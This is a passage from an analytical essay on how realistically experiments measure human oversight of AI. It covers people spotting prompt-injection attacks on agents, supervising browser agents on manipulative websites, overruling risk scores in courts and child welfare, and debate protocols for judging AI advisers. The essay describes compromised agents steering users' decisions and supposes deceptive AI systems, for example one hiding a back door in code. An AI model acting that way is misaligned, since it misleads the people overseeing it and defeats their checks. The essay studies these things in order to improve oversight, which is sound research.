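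The alert seemed to help most where the agent's work was easy to check. Compared with the one-time notice, it raised the share of attacks noticed from 6% to 40% when the agent wrote cover letters, but only from 8% to 15% when it compared travel options. Only about 20 people with the alert did each task, so 40% is roughly eight people and 15% is roughly three.

The alert's advantage over the other warnings might shrink in real use. All three of each participant's tasks contained an attack, so participants had no chance to learn that alerts can be false. A real detector would also interrupt people over harmless output, and they might come to dismiss its alerts as quickly as Chrome users dismissed the most common certificate warning.

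Li and colleagues also describe an "expert's paradox", in which technical professionals did worse than other people. With the one-time notice, professionals noticed 6.8% of attacks and others noticed 9.6%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

### A realistic scene without realistic motives

Li and colleagues report, as evidence of ecological validity, that every participant rated the tasks at least moderately realistic and that 78.6% chose one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale. They conclude that the low noticing rates reflect genuine susceptibility rather than an artificial setup.

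But participants were asked how well the tasks reflected real-world use of agents. A participant can find the résumés and the email program convincing and still read less carefully than she would at work. Fahl and colleagues more usefully asked their students whether they had behaved as usual, and could check the answers against real passwords.

The unanimity is also a reason for doubt. None of the 303 participants chose either of the two lowest ratings, so the question can't be used to identify anyone for whom the simulation failed. Participants answered it at the end of a paid session, next to a question about whether they would recommend the experiment to raise awareness of AI safety. In that setting, a participant who wanted to help the researchers, Orne's "good subject", would know which answer they hoped for.

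Psychologists distinguish mundane realism from experimental realism. The encyclopedia entry *Realism, Experimental* defines mundane realism as how closely a study resembles everyday life. Experimental realism is how much the situation engages participants and makes them take it seriously. HAT-Lab's ratings mainly concern mundane realism.

An experiment can have experimental realism without looking like everyday life. Wilson, Westgate and Aronson (2025), in *The Art of Experimentation in the Laboratory and Online*, defend a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith. Participants spent an hour putting spools on a tray and turning pegs, then agreed to tell the next person that it had been fun. Those paid a trivial sum for this later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid $20, supposedly because they had no other excuse for the lie. Hardly anyone turns pegs for half an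 hour in ordinary life, but the participants really did mislead someone and felt uncomfortable about it. Wilson and colleagues contrast this with a survey of speakers at a school board meeting. The setting would be real, but most speakers would presumably say what they already believed, so the survey couldn't show what happens when people argue against their own views.

HAT-Lab has the opposite problem from the peg experiment. The hiring manager's screen looks realistic, but the participant will never work with the person she hires. Crowdworkers also received a fixed hourly rate for a study of planned length, so careful checking earned them no extra money.

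A real manager has other chances to catch the mistake. She may remember a previous hire who looked good on paper, a colleague may read the same résumés, and the candidate still has to come to an interview. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers limit beforehand what an agent can do, plan the work with it, watch it and review the results later. HAT-Lab mostly tests whether one person spots a problem during or just after a short task. A primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, argues against treating oversight as an individual user's burden. If several people check the agent's work, the share of attacks that one person notices is a poor guide to how many succeed.

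People in real workplaces wouldn't necessarily catch more attacks. A manager who has used an agent for months without trouble may check it less than someone who started using it ten minutes ago. HAT-Lab's participants had also just answered questions about how often they double-check AI output, which may have primed them to check, although a tutorial then encouraged them to concentrate on the task. The 8.6% figure could therefore be too high or too low.

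### Promises to be more careful

Li and colleagues propose using HAT-Lab as a "security flight simulator", in which people learn from harmless failures. Their main evidence is that, in the groups with the reminder or the alert, over 90% of those who noticed a problem said they would be more cautious with agents in the future.

Participants answered right after the session, when they already knew about the attacks. For example, they read in the questionnaire for the cover letter task that one letter contained manipulated content, and they answered a question about how serious this was. If they read this before starting the next task, it also alerted them to the remaining attacks. After such a disclosure, most people would say they planned to be more careful.

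Results from HAT-Lab suggest that people's own accounts of their vigilance do little to predict whether they will notice an attack. Participants who had said beforehand that they often or always double-check AI output noticed 8.3% of attacks, compared with 8.2% for everyone else. People who noticed at least one attack had rated their own vigilance slightly higher than the rest (4.31 versus 4.06 out of 5), but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

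Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six programming tasks with a coding agent to measure what they did after a failure. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden fault that the automatic checks missed, and participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults. They fixed 12 of 24 when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a trouble-free task came in between. Any extra caution after an obvious failure may therefore fade within a single task, although the second figure comes from only six people, and overall participants did no better after an obvious failure than before one.

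Another result from the same experiment is more favorable to the flight simulator. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done, and the share of hidden faults they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Everyone got the same feedback, so practice may explain some of the rise. Even if the feedback helped, the improvement might not last. The hospital's phishing training, which also relied on harmless failures, had only a small effect.

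### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

An agent can also work against its user without being hacked, if a website manipulates it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, 2025) built 16 websites with manipulative designs, such as a pre-checked box for sharing personal data or an extra item slipped into the shopping cart. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, on the other eight. They watched a recording of Operator and could pause it, let it continue if they approved, or skip the task if they disagreed.

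Tang and colleagues report that supervision made people less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, but their detailed results show an improvement in only ten. In four tasks, everyone succeeded with and without supervision, and in the other two, people did worse with it. About 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person could change a success rate by 9 percentage points.

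Much of the improvement probably came from Operator rather than from the people watching it. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator alone, it avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. The table shows the average success rate for each set of tasks.

| | People alone | People supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 11 tasks in which Operator avoided the manipulation | 90% | 98% |
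| 5 tasks in which Operator stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

In the first row, a supervisor could succeed by letting the recording play. Human judgment mattered mainly in the second row, where supervisors still failed almost half the time.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 48 people supervising agents in a live web environment. The way they supervised an agent had a more reliable effect on how often they encountered its problematic actions than on whether they could correct them.

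Tang and colleagues attribute the improvement to caution, since participants often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected. But participants lost nothing by stopping. The shopper was a fictional John Doe, no trash bags would be delivered, and participants could move on to the next task. Skipping was also the only way to object to a recording, whereas a real user could take over, uncheck the box and continue. Someone who needed the trash bags would probably be slower to give up.

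In three of the tasks, giving up was the only response that counted as success. One task was to comment on a video, but the site required registration first. Only 25% of supervisors avoided registering, compared with 40% of people working alone. The others may not have made a mistake, because someone who wants to comment could reasonably decide to create an account.

Participants also had little reason to protect John Doe's data or money. One said he didn't want an agent to shop for him "because it's my money". People might therefore stop more often when an agent is spending their own money, or refuse to use one at all. To test this, researchers could give participants $20 to spend through an agent on something they want, and let them keep both the purchase and the change. Stopping would then mean going without the item, and carelessness would cost them money.

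### Testing people on their own work

Researchers would get better evidence on compromised agents by placing the same hazard in participants' own work, which Anthropic's experiment with testers did not do. At a company that already uses an agent to rank job applicants, researchers could, with the company's agreement, add an invented applicant, have the agent rank him too highly, and record whether anyone questions the ranking before the interviews. They would also need to count how often managers question sound rankings. The managers would be choosing people they will have to work with, and their colleagues could also catch the error. The invented applicant must not take a real person's place on the shortlist, and the company should not learn which managers missed the error.

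Li and colleagues suggest running HAT-Lab inside organizations for weeks or months. This would show whether people's attention fades as they get used to an agent, but invented tasks would still have no consequences.

Researchers could also validate a simulation by checking whether it predicts later behavior. They could test people in HAT-Lab and then record how many planted errors those people catch in their own work over the following months. Canfield's phishing test did poorly on a similar check against records from people's home computers. The current HAT-Lab would be hard to check this way, because each person faces only three attacks and 72% of participants noticed none, so most people have the same score. It would need more tasks per person, some with easier attacks and some with none. To test the claim about caution, researchers could randomly assign half of a company's staff to a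 HAT-Lab session and compare the two halves' catch rates a few months later.

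## Overruling risk scores online and on the job

Researchers can't ethically give child-welfare staff false information about which children are in danger, though they can secretly enter an invented applicant in a company's hiring process. A software fault once gave false information of this kind to staff at a hotline in Pennsylvania. Around the same time, researchers were studying similar decisions online, using crowdworkers instead of officials.

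### Risk scores and the person who can overrule them

A risk score estimates how likely a bad outcome is. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial, and may require bail, a deposit meant to ensure that they return to court. Many judges see a score calculated from the defendant's age and criminal record. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on these scores, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note that most of the scores come from simple statistical formulas, not modern machine learning.

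They cite an analysis of six bail tools with accuracy values (AUC) of 0.64 to 0.73. This means that if one defendant goes on to offend or miss court and another doesn't, the score ranks the first as riskier 64 to 73 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. Because errors are this common, it matters a lot whether the judge can tell when to ignore the score.

Lawmakers often assume that a person can overrule a risk score. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists it among those the EU postponed. National Law Review's *EU Digital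 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment delaying them took effect on July 27, 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for standalone systems, which include many used in law enforcement and hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products.

Article 14 also says that overseers should be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system even when there is information available that it is wrong. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, and a commission error when they act on a wrong recommendation. Agreeing with a score is not in itself automation bias, because the score may be right. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to ignore a system's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when the advice is better than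 one's own judgment.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) objects that Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for oversight without examining how AI changes the overseer's decisions. The studies below are American, so the Act doesn't apply to the officials in them, but they test the same assumption.

### Crowdworkers predicting rearrest

In a June 2018 experiment reported in *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), 554 crowdworkers each read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant would be rearrested or miss court if released. A randomly chosen 304 participants also saw a risk score. The table shows an accuracy score (1 minus the average squared error) and the share of false positives, meaning defendants whom participants rated as likely to be rearrested or miss court but who did neither.

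| | Accuracy score | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| Crowdworkers with the risk score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Risk score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The risk score helped people, but they would have done better by copying it. People who were more confident in their predictions were less accurate. Their opinions of the risk score's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on their 25 defendants.

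About 30% of the released defendants in Green and Chen's data offended or missed court. If the rate was similar in the experiment, someone who answered "30%" for every defendant would have had an accuracy score of 1 − (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²), or 0.79, which is slightly higher than the score of the crowdworkers who saw the risk score.

Participants had little reason to try harder. They earned $2 plus a bonus of up to $2 for accuracy, and the bonus formula rewarded honest estimates. But copying the risk score would have raised the bonus only from $1.51, the average for people without the score, to about $1.61. Half the participants finished within 12 minutes, including a tutorial and two surveys.

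The participants also had almost no good grounds for overruling the score. The profiles contained the five facts the score was based on, plus the defendant's race and gender. Participants had no police report that might show a defendant was more dangerous than his record suggested, or lawyer to explain why he had missed court before. The experiment could therefore show people overruling a score for bad reasons but rarely for good ones.

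Green and Chen found that participants used the score differently depending on the defendant's race. When the score was higher than the average prediction of people who hadn't seen it, it moved predictions 68% of the way toward the score for black defendants and 54% for white ones. Participants also predicted a higher risk than the score in 30% of their estimates for black defendants and 22% for white ones. This second difference seems to have arisen because participants counted facts such as earlier arrests again, although the score already included them.

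The first difference is small. When the score pushed predictions up, it raised them by an average of 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. A gap of about one point could still matter over thousands of cases, but this experiment can't show whether it would change how a judge treats anyone.

Small changes to such experiments can greatly affect their results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an earlier study in which laypeople predicted reoffending fairly well, probably because they learned after each answer whether it was right. People did considerably worse in studies without this feedback. A judge may wait months to learn what a released defendant did, and never learns what a jailed one would have done.

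### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, hotline workers take reports of child abuse and neglect and decide which families to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records such as a family's earlier welfare cases and criminal history. It also flags the highest-risk cases as "mandatory", and workers need a supervisor's approval to drop one.

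A fault made some database searches return zero, so the risk score could leave out part of a family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with scores recalculated later. Most were the same or close. The table shows what workers did when the two scores were further apart.

| What the worker saw | Recalculated result | Families investigated |
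|---|---|---|
| Score of 11–15 | Higher score | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 | Same or lower score | About 30% |
| Mandatory flag | All flagged cases | 66% |
| Mandatory flag | No flag needed | 57% |

The two rates for each kind of screen differ, so the workers weren't following the screen blindly. But they did take the tool into account. After its launch, the share of cases investigated rose from 58% to 71% among those that deserved a mandatory flag, while the overall share stayed at about 45%.

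De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers did well because they could still hear the call and open the family's records, which contained the missing history. But someone who gives the score some weight and also reads the file would make the same decisions without suspecting a fault, so the workers may not have recognized that a score was wrong.

The workers were much better at avoiding omission errors than commission errors. They often investigated families whose scores were too low, but they also investigated 57% of the families with an unnecessary mandatory flag. Below the highest scores, they treated families with inflated scores much like those with correct ones. Part of the reason may be that workers could investigate a low-scoring family without a supervisor's approval but needed approval to drop a flagged one. Workers are also likely to worry more about missing an abused child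 than about ordering an unnecessary visit.

Not every mismatch came from the fault, which weakens the evidence. Some arose because information about a family changed after the call, for example when the person suspected of abuse turned out to be someone else. If investigations produced information that raised the recalculated score, investigated families' original scores would look too low even if the workers had noticed nothing. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these later changes probably affected the scores less than the fault did.

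### A judge with and without the score

Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomized trial of a bail score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in a real court. The PSA uses nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history. Another formula turns its scores into a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the defendant on a signed promise. The judge saw this advice in a random half of the cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The percentages in the table come from the case counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint.

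| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Decision differed from the advice | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Differed when the advice was cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Differed when the advice was release | 15% | 11% |
| Judge required cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge agreed with the advice in 75.5% of cases after seeing it, but would apparently have agreed in about 70% without seeing it. Showing the advice raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (95% interval roughly 2 to 10). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges in the trial followed the recommendation 70% of the time, but that figure is close to the rate of agreement when the advice was hidden. As at the hotline, the score changed which people received the stricter decision but hardly changed how many did.

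In Green and Chen's experiment, crowdworkers who saw the score moved their predictions 61% of the way toward it. In Dane County, showing the advice removed about 19% of the disagreements with it. The two measures are only loosely comparable, because one uses estimated risks and the other yes-or-no decisions, but they suggest that the crowdworkers gave the score far more weight than decision-makers in Dane County gave the advice.

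Officials elsewhere have also often gone against the advice. Green and Chen describe an earlier study of Kentucky, which has required courts to consult a risk assessment since 2011. The tool recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants, but the share released this way rose only to 35% and then fell back.

The evidence on race is mixed. In Dane County, the PSA did not significantly change the accuracy of decisions about white or non-white defendants. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, found no substantial effect on racial differences but some signs that the score made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter with high-risk men. But in Virginia, judges who departed from a sentencing tool's advice tended to give black defendants longer sentences, according to a study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi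 describe. Green and Chen's concern about uneven use was therefore reasonable, but they couldn't predict from their experiment where the problem would occur.

### What changes on the job

Officials can learn things about a case that a risk score leaves out, and a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues suggests that this can help or hurt their decisions. Some judges made better decisions than an algorithm, apparently because they considered details such as aggravating circumstances. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, even though the address predicted little. An online study that leaves out the case file removes both the good judges' advantage and one source of the weaker judges' mistakes.

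Workers in Allegheny County had learned to read the records before any score existed, and that experience probably mattered. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. If new workers learn the job with a score always on the screen, they may never get used to deciding without it.

Officials are also accountable for their decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which accountability reduced automation bias, but accountability could also push people toward whichever error attracts less blame. A judge may expect more criticism for releasing someone who then commits a violent crime than for jailing someone harmless. However, the judge in Dane County was usually more lenient than the formula.

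People on the job see cases for years, so their use of a score can change. In Virginia, as in Kentucky, the tool's influence declined over time. A 12-minute experiment can't detect such a change, and it may overestimate the effect of a score by measuring it when the score is new.

The task differs too, because Green and Chen's participants estimated risk, while a judge also has to consider how jail would harm the defendant. Green and Chen (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that better predictions may not lead to better decisions if a score makes people focus on reducing risk at the expense of other goals. An experiment in which participants only make predictions can't measure this effect.

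Time pressure may increase reliance on a score, and researchers can add it to an ordinary experiment. In a University of Washington thesis, *Improving Experimental Methods to Capture Real-World Human-AI Perceptions and Interactions*, Haduong (2025) argues that simple changes to a task, its setting or its incentives can make participants behave more realistically. Part of the thesis covers performance pressure, which is common at work but usually missing from laboratory studies. A related paper, *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), studies how this pressure affects people's use of an AI's advice.

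Researchers studying risk scores could randomly give half the participants 20 seconds per defendant and the other half unlimited time, and include some wrong scores in both groups. If the rushed group followed more of the wrong scores, time pressure would be the likely cause. A field study could hardly establish this, because a hotline's busiest days may also bring different kinds of calls. But the experiment would still lack the case files and accountability of real casework, and time pressure might affect experienced officials differently.

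### Experts who follow an agent's advice

The small effect of the score in Dane County doesn't mean that professionals generally resist advice from AI. The analysts whom Herdagdelen and colleagues studied sided with their coding agent in 86% of analytical decisions, 36 points above chance. In Dane County, the score increased agreement by 5.6 points.

The study tests people's decisions, but under very different conditions. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a report from a German AI news site, describes a task of about an hour for a fictional farming cooperative, so no farmer would lose anything if the analysts chose badly. The agent also did much of the work and argued for its option, while the PSA gave the judge a recommendation on a case he had to decide anyway. Since neither option was wrong, the 86% measures influence, not automation bias.

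Herdagdelen and colleagues also found that 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents the results as a challenge to the usual assumption that experts still make the important decisions. The results also suggest that a written explanation is poor evidence of independent oversight, because an official who records sensible reasons may have taken them from the system.

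### When nobody can see the correct answer

To tell whether overruling a score was right, researchers need to know what would have happened under the other decision. If a judge requires bail, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have committed a crime after release on a signed promise. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes they can see.

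A randomized trial partly solves this problem. Suppose a judge handles 1,000 cases without a score and releases 750 people, of whom 150 commit new crimes. In another 1,000 cases, he sees the score and releases 740 people, of whom 140 commit new crimes. The number who would commit a crime if released, *T*, is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. Without the score, he required bail from 250 people. Of these, *T* − 150 would have committed a crime if released, so the other 250 − (*T* − 150) = 400 − *T* bail decisions were unnecessary. With the score, he required bail from 260 people, and 260 − (*T* − 140) = 400 − *T* of those decisions were unnecessary. The score therefore prevented ten mistaken releases without adding unnecessary bail, whatever the value of *T*.

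Using this approach, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in mistaken releases, unnecessary bail or total errors when the judge saw the PSA's advice. The method can't show how often the judge was wrong, because *T* cancels out only in the comparison. It also relies on recorded offenses, so it misses crimes the police never learn about.

The trial had no group in which bail was set by the formula alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for how well the formula would have performed. They still found that following it would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did. They prefer the judge's decisions if one unnecessary bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as one mistaken release. At lower ratios, they could not determine which is better.

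Online studies can therefore mislead us about how much people err when using risk scores, and in what way. Green and Chen's participants became more accurate with a score and would have done even better by copying it. The judge in Dane County became no more accurate, and copying the advice would have led to more unnecessary bail. The judge's overrides weren't always right, but discouraging them, which the online results might seem to support, could have made decisions worse.

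Green and Chen could check every prediction only because they used defendants whom judges had already released. This left out people who had seemed too dangerous to release, and a judge may know something about them that the score doesn't reflect. The hotline data have a similar gap because there is no comparable record of what happened to children in families the workers did not investigate. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11–15, more than half of those whose displayed score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. This supports the workers' decisions to investigate.

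Researchers could get closer to the correct answers by giving working judges the full files of defendants released years ago, with some scores deliberately altered. The researchers would already know the outcomes, and the judges would have their usual information and experience. But nobody would go to jail because of the judges' answers, so researchers would still need to run a test in a real court to show whether judges take the same care when their decisions could send someone to jail.

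## Judging AI debates in experiments

A judge who doubts a risk score can check it against the defendant's file, but people may have no such check on an AI system with far more knowledge than they have. For example, if the system reports no back door in a million lines of code, its overseers may be unable to confirm this themselves. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight.

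The problem also affects training. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers and train the model to earn higher ratings. If the raters can't tell a true answer from a convincing false one, this training rewards answers for sounding right.

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers and a person, called the judge, decides which is right. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this comparison and describes consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human ratings.

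### Stories the judge can't read

Michael and colleagues created a gap in knowledge by using science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. The judge saw only a question about the story, two possible answers, the debaters' arguments and the short passages they quoted, which software marked as genuine. The 19 participants, including 12 members of New York University's debating team and six of the researchers, served as both debaters and judges. Everyone earned an hourly wage regardless of results, but a leaderboard ranked judges by a score that rewarded well-placed confidence and deducted a little for each extra round. After each debate, participants learned the correct answer.

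Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (P=0.04). The researchers started collecting consultancies about four months after debates, and the group of debaters changed over time, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage, with 78% accuracy compared with 80% for consultancy.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of story but only AI debaters. For the main test, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument and another copy of the model picked the most persuasive. The researchers recruited 30 crowdworkers at $35 an hour and trained them for a week on easier questions, showing them the correct answers. After a second week of harder questions without answers, they kept 21 people. These judges were right 88% of the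 time with debate and 78% with consultancy. On a separate set of questions, people who saw no arguments were right 60% of the time. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who read a finished transcript.

### Disputed claims and unfamiliar science

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose claims about COVID-19 because people are more likely to have strong opinions about them than about the plot of an obscure story. One claim was about whether homemade masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The researchers screened 650 people and selected 34 who accepted the scientific consensus on the disease and 34 skeptics. Participants' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after a debate and fell from 61% to 60% after a consultancy. The advantage of debate over consultancy was 15 points among people with mainstream views,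 but 5 points and not statistically significant among skeptics.

The design may have favored debate. All 68 people did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, partly for their thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. The debate judges were therefore more practiced and probably more careful, though their accuracy before the debates was only slightly higher than the full group's before the consultancies.

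In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online and asked each of them one question about a topic such as nuclear fusion or supersonic aircraft. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which had no hidden text to consult but presumably knew more about these subjects than the participants did. Accuracy rose significantly with debate, from 41% to 58%, and went from 51% to 49% with consultancy.

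| Study and debaters | Before or without arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o | 61% (consultancy), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% (consultancy), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

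Carro's result is weaker than the rise in accuracy suggests, because the debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing. The reported percentages imply 92 people in that group and 80 in the consultancy group. The 9-point difference in their final accuracy has a rough 95% interval of −6 to 24 points. Two other groups in the experiment also judged a debate before discussing it with others. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, which is better evidence that debate helped.

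Debate beat consultancy by 9 or 10 points in four of the five comparisons, although accuracy with debate ranged from 58% to 88%. The exception was Michael's test with GPT-4. GPT-4 quoted far less of the stories than people did and often repeated itself, but this may not fully explain the result, because debate had the advantage in Khan's first pilot, which also used GPT-4 without selecting the best drafts. Michael's test was also small enough that chance could barely have hidden a 10-point advantage.

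### A hidden text instead of expertise

Hiding a story from the judge probably makes debate look more effective than it would be with a real gap in expertise. Everything the judge needs is in one short text, and a genuine quotation can settle a question because the text determines the plot. Expert knowledge is often harder to quote. A doctor may recognize a disease because she has seen hundreds of cases, yet be unable to point to a sentence that proves the diagnosis.

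Outside fiction, a genuine quotation can also contain a false claim. Rahman's debaters could cite both reliable and unreliable websites, which may be one reason their judges were right less often than Khan's. Carro's debaters had no shared text to quote from. Khan and colleagues warned that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of events in which it was right. They tested this with AI judges, whose accuracy fell when debaters could only argue and rose when debaters could only quote. None of the four studies made this comparison with human judges.

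The size of the gap between what judges and debaters know also matters. In two studies from 2022, Parrish and colleagues let judges skim the story for 90 seconds, and debate didn't significantly improve their accuracy. The skimming may not explain the result, because the debates lasted only one or two turns and judges couldn't ask questions. It is still reasonable to worry that debate adds less when judges can learn most of what they need in a few minutes, since real overseers can often look something up.

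### Debaters who are told what to argue

In all four studies, researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend. A real system would usually give its own answer, and a wrong answer could be an honest mistake or an attempt to mislead.

Assigned positions probably raise accuracy when the debaters are AI models, because developers train these models to be honest and the models are often bad at lying on request. Khan and colleagues had to revise their instructions repeatedly to stop debaters from conceding when they had the wrong answer. In Michael's study, judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time. Carro and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they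 believe. A system that believed a wrong answer might therefore be more persuasive than one assigned to argue for it.

Better debaters could also help the judge. In 67% of the debates that Khan's judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had used the evidence poorly. When the researchers switched to less persuasive models, human judges became less accurate. These results suggest that debate may work better as models improve, at least if both sides improve equally and the one with the right answer can prove it.

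Carro and colleagues mention a 2024 study that let debaters choose their own positions, but its judges were AI models. In the four studies with human judges, the debaters' only task was to win the argument. These studies therefore can't show what happens if both debaters would benefit from the same false answer and neither exposes it.

### An answer key and a careful judge

Every question in these experiments had one right and one wrong answer. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and found unambiguous. An overseer may have to choose between two wrong answers, or decide a question on which experts disagree. Accuracy would probably be lower on such questions, though researchers may be unable to measure it. Rahman's study used claims that the public disputed, but the researchers still needed claims that scientific articles could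 settle.

The judges in the two story experiments were also unusually well prepared. Khan and colleagues dropped nine of their 30 recruits for often disagreeing with the others or for writing poor explanations. They didn't select for accuracy, but found afterwards that ranking people by accuracy gave nearly the same order. The 88% therefore comes from a selected group with weeks of practice. Carro's participants judged one debate each, and their 58% may be closer to what untrained people would achieve, although the harder questions and the lack of quotations probably also lowered it.

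None of the four studies randomly assigned judges to receive training or higher pay, so the effect of either is unknown. In Michael's analysis of mistakes, judges had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other, in 25% of the human debates they got wrong. In 38%, they had overlooked a clear argument from the debater with the right answer. An overseer with many decisions to make in little time would presumably do both more often.

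Using several judges could make up for some of this, though six judges cost six times as much as one. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six judgments of the same question and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy with debate rose to 95–98%. Carro and colleagues got 65% with a similar method.

### Knowing that someone is wrong

Judges of a debate know that one side is wrong. This knowledge probably makes them read more carefully, as would a warning that some emails in a test are phishing. The warning is partly realistic, because disagreement between two systems would also alert a real overseer. An overseer with a single adviser would get no such signal. If people trust an ordinary chatbot more than judges trusted the single advisers ("consultants") in the experiments, they will accept more of its wrong answers, and debate could have a larger advantage than the experiments found.

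However, the consultants were wrong half the time. Most useful advisers are right much more often, which could reverse the ranking. Rahman's session counts imply that judges were right 84% of the time after hearing a consultant with the right answer and 37% after hearing one with the wrong answer. The table shows how accurate the same judges would be with a more reliable consultant.

| Share of answers on which the consultant is right | Judge's accuracy after consultancy | Judge's accuracy after debate |
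|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% | 70% |

The first figure differs slightly from the reported 60% because the consultants were wrong in just over half of the sessions. With Michael's human consultants, the two methods would be equally accurate if the consultant were right about 85% of the time.

The calculation assumes that judges would react the same way to a more reliable adviser. They would probably trust it more, which would help when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. Average accuracy may also be the wrong goal. An average of 79% is not very reassuring if the adviser misleads people only on the few questions where the damage would be greatest. Consultancy was designed to represent this case, so the experiments are more informative about a deceptive system than about an ordinary one that sometimes makes mistakes.

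None of the four studies varied how often the consultant was wrong. They all found debate better than consultancy, but they don't show that this would hold if the consultant were mostly reliable.

### Why researchers simulate the gap

Researchers need to know the correct answer to score a judge, so they can't use questions whose answers no person can check. Instead, they choose questions that some people can answer and recruit judges who can't. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that no current experiment can fully reproduce the supervision of a system more capable than people.

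Khan and colleagues also had a practical reason to hide the text. When an AI judge had the same information as the debaters, it could rely on its own knowledge and ignore the debate. They had GPT-4 debate in front of a weaker model, Claude 2, and found no improvement. Hiding the text forced the judge to depend on the debaters, so the researchers could compare ways of arguing.

This is a good defense if the aim is only to rank methods. The advantage was similar across stories, disputed claims and science questions, which is some evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the hidden text, although it may depend on how often the adviser is wrong. The defense doesn't help a company that needs to know how often judges err, because the error rate ranged from 12% to 42% across the experiments.

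### No real practice to compare with

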